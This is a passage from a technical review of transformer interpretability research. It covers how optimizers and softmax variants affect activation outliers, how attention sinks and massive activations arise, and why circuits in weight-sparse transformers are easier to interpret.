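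Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, looked for an optimizer that was as fast as Adam but did not produce outliers. Their OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's rescaling in the rotated axes and rotates the resulting step back. They also changed the softmax inside attention heads:

softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

The extra 1 lets a head attend to almost nothing. If ten tokens each have a score of −6, an ordinary softmax gives each 10% of the attention, but softmax-1 gives all ten together 2.4%.

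The results below come from models with 130 million parameters. Those that used gradient descent trained for eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Softmax | Learned weights in the rescaling step | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | One for the whole vector | 140.0 |
| RMSProp, which rescales updates as Adam does | softmax-1 | One for the whole vector | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | softmax-1 | One for the whole vector | 5.0 |
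| Gradient descent without momentum | softmax-1 | One for the whole vector | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | One for the whole vector | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | One for the whole vector | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 188.4 |

The optimizer matters, since it is the only difference between a kurtosis of 140 and one of 3 in the first five rows. But changing the optimizer did not remove the outliers when the model kept either an ordinary softmax or a learned weight for each coordinate. The learned weights can be folded into neighbouring matrices without changing the outputs, but during training they are separate parameters that scale one coordinate each.

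This also explains why LayerNorm was ruled out earlier. If several causes can each produce outliers, removing only LayerNorm or only Adam will change little.

In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis separately for the first token of each text and for later tokens. With an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam lowered the average kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but that of the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. It is unclear why the first token's large values still fell on particular coordinates, since neither the optimizer nor the rescaling step favoured any. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed either number, and both fell below 7 only when it was combined with softmax-1.

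Tests of another optimizer support the same conclusion. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon. Muon writes the gradient of a whole weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the strength of each direction, then makes all the strengths equal. Rotating the gradient matrix rotates the update in the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes.

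Switching from Adam to Muon lowered excess kurtosis only from about 1,819 to 1,575. Park and colleagues had kept Adam for the token embeddings, but using Muon for those too still left it at 361. They then used a rescaling step with a single learned weight and added a learned matrix after the embeddings that could spread outliers over many coordinates. Either change alone helped but left excess kurtosis above 60. With both, it fell to 0.04 and stayed near zero over a trillion tokens of training. In a shorter run, the model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 with Adam.

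*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* also reports that optimizers that don't rescale each weight separately greatly reduce outliers in models of up to 7 billion parameters. So changing the optimizer can remove the effect in small models, but larger ones have also needed architectural changes.

### Privilege without coordinates

In 2026, Guda proposed a kind of privilege that depends on what the model is predicting rather than on fixed coordinates. For each state of the stream, Guda removes the unembedding direction of the predicted token, then ranks the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across prompts.

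Guda then scrambled groups of these directions about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of text generation. Scrambling the group with the most variation changed the text almost immediately, at token 1.17 on average, and produced a different kind of response in 42.3% of cases. Scrambling the next group changed the text several tokens later and usually didn't change the kind of response. Scrambling a random group of 12 directions had no effect until about token 23.

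This shows that some parts of the stream affect the output more than others, but scrambling directions with more variation also moves the stream further, which may explain some of the difference. Guda also finds it striking that the prediction's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, but almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

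Rotating the residual stream would not change Guda's ordering, because the unembedding directions would rotate with it. The ordering therefore doesn't depend on special coordinates and doesn't explain why they exist.

### A place for idle heads to attend

The large values at the first token have a function. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, it usually attends to the first token, which serves as an attention sink. Some neurons reduce a head's effect by steering its attention there. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. In their own models, the share fell from 46% to 4% with softmax-1, which removes the need for a sink.

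The first token is special because it is the only one that every token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a text attend to one another, an attention sink still formed, but at the fifth token.

In most models, the sink token has massive activations, which are enormous values on a few coordinates of the residual stream. They arise in an early MLP layer and persist through the middle layers because later components mostly don't change them. They carry almost no information about the text, but they act as a control signal on fixed coordinates that lets heads throughout the network switch off. A signal that marks an off position should look the same in every text. *TWEO* (2026) describes extreme outliers as artefacts of training that do not depend on the data, but this independence doesn't show that they have no function.

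*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how a model can recognise the first token whatever word it is. The first token can attend only to itself, so for that token the attention layer reduces to the same linear map in every text. Training can shape this map to turn almost any first token towards one trigger direction, which a later MLP layer amplifies. Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in many heads.

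*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger in Llama 3.2 1B to a single coordinate. Mao, Chen and colleagues fed the model random tokens and examined the input to the second block's MLP layer. On coordinate 894, the first token had a value of about 8.8, while the other tokens ranged from about −0.8 to 1.0. On every other coordinate, the first token had an absolute value below 2.

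A gated MLP layer can turn this moderate value into a much larger one. Both of a neuron's read directions respond in proportion to the coordinate's value x, so their product grows roughly as x² when x is large and the gate is open. Tripling x then multiplies the output by about nine. Mao and colleagues calculated from the weights that neuron 1417 produces nearly all of this growth. Its write direction is concentrated on a few coordinates, which reach values of around 400.

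This is a control signal that passes from one coordinate to one neuron and then to a few coordinates that many heads read. The other five models Mao and colleagues tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, also had one such coordinate, but two or three neurons amplified it. The method looks for the coordinate on which the first two tokens differ most, so it would return a single coordinate even if several contributed. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a few models are more diffuse, and they don't explain why training settles on a particular coordinate.

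Forcing coordinate 894 at the first token to −7.5 or lower removed the massive activations and reduced the first token's average share of attention in the next block from 0.89 to 0.46. Some of the remaining 0.46 is automatic, because the first token can only attend to itself. In a ten-token text, the first token's average share would still be 0.29 if every token spread its attention evenly.

But the share stayed near 0.89 at every value down to −2.5, including 0. Other tokens had values close to 0 on this coordinate without becoming sinks, so something else about the first token must also matter. Pushing the coordinate strongly in the opposite direction can turn the sink off, but the experiment does not show that the sink depends on the coordinate's normal value of 8.8.

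### Sinks without massive activations

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations cause sinks. In the models it examined, sinks appeared only after the layer where the massive activations arose. From that layer on, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The overwriting experiment in Llama supports this order of events for ordinary models.

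Park and colleagues used Muon to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had no massive activations, yet many of its heads still attended heavily to the first token. Massive activations therefore aren't necessary for this behavior. In those heads, the vectors that determine attention had large values spread over many coordinates, while in the model trained with Adam the large values were on only a few. Both models could switch heads off, so the control signal needs a direction that the heads can read, but it doesn't need special coordinates.

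Gated attention gives heads another way to switch off. It multiplies a head's output by a learned gate value, so the head can contribute almost nothing wherever it attends. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that gating halved the largest values in the stream (the massive activations) but changed attention to the first token (the sink) by no more than the variation between training runs. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, yet 29.7% of attention still went to the first token.

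*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats attention to the first token as an implicit gate on each head, and points out that such gates may still form in a model with explicit ones. It gives a similar example from DeepSeek-V4, where the first token can still receive a substantial share of attention even though the model has a learned sink parameter to absorb spare attention.

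A sink may also do more than absorb attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the common view that a sink lets a head do nothing, which limits how much information tokens exchange. It also cites an analysis of models that process images and text, in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. If so, the signal is not purely a control signal.

### Networks with very few weights

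In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) deliberately made residual coordinates special. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Weight sparsity breaks the rotation symmetry. A neuron that reads only the first of two coordinates has the read direction (1, 0), which needs one nonzero weight. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), which needs two. In a stream with thousands of coordinates, a typical rotation would turn a handful of nonzero weights into thousands, so sparse training strongly favors putting signals on single coordinates. As the researchers made the weights sparser, the kurtosis of the residual stream rose.

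Control signals sat on single coordinates in some of the circuits. One circuit determined whether a model closed a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averaged a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and wrote the result to coordinate 1249, which tracked the nesting depth of the lists. A later head turned this graded value into a yes-or-no signal on coordinate 1079, which made the model output two closing brackets when it was on.

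The later head used an attention sink as its threshold. Suppose the sink has a fixed score of 5 and competes with one other token. If that token scores 2 in a flat list and 8 in a nested one, its share of the attention rises from about 5% to about 95%. The switch therefore sits on one coordinate, but a softmax produces it rather than a neuron's activation function.

Gao and colleagues predicted that the circuit would make errors on long lists because it takes an average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The full model failed on long nested lists, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the dense models use a similar method.

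Single neurons also carried content. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, a model used one neuron that responded to any opening quotation mark and another whose sign showed whether the mark was single or double. An attention head used the first neuron's signal, which is closer to control, to decide where to attend, and copied the second neuron's signal, which is content, from that position.

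The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, but even here the opening-bracket signal first appeared on three coordinates. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions. Still, at the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people could interpret many of the remaining weights individually, far more often than in dense models.

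Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues also used one to study an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The dense model evidently had a usable direction for the same signal, but the experiment gave no evidence that this direction lay along one of its coordinates.
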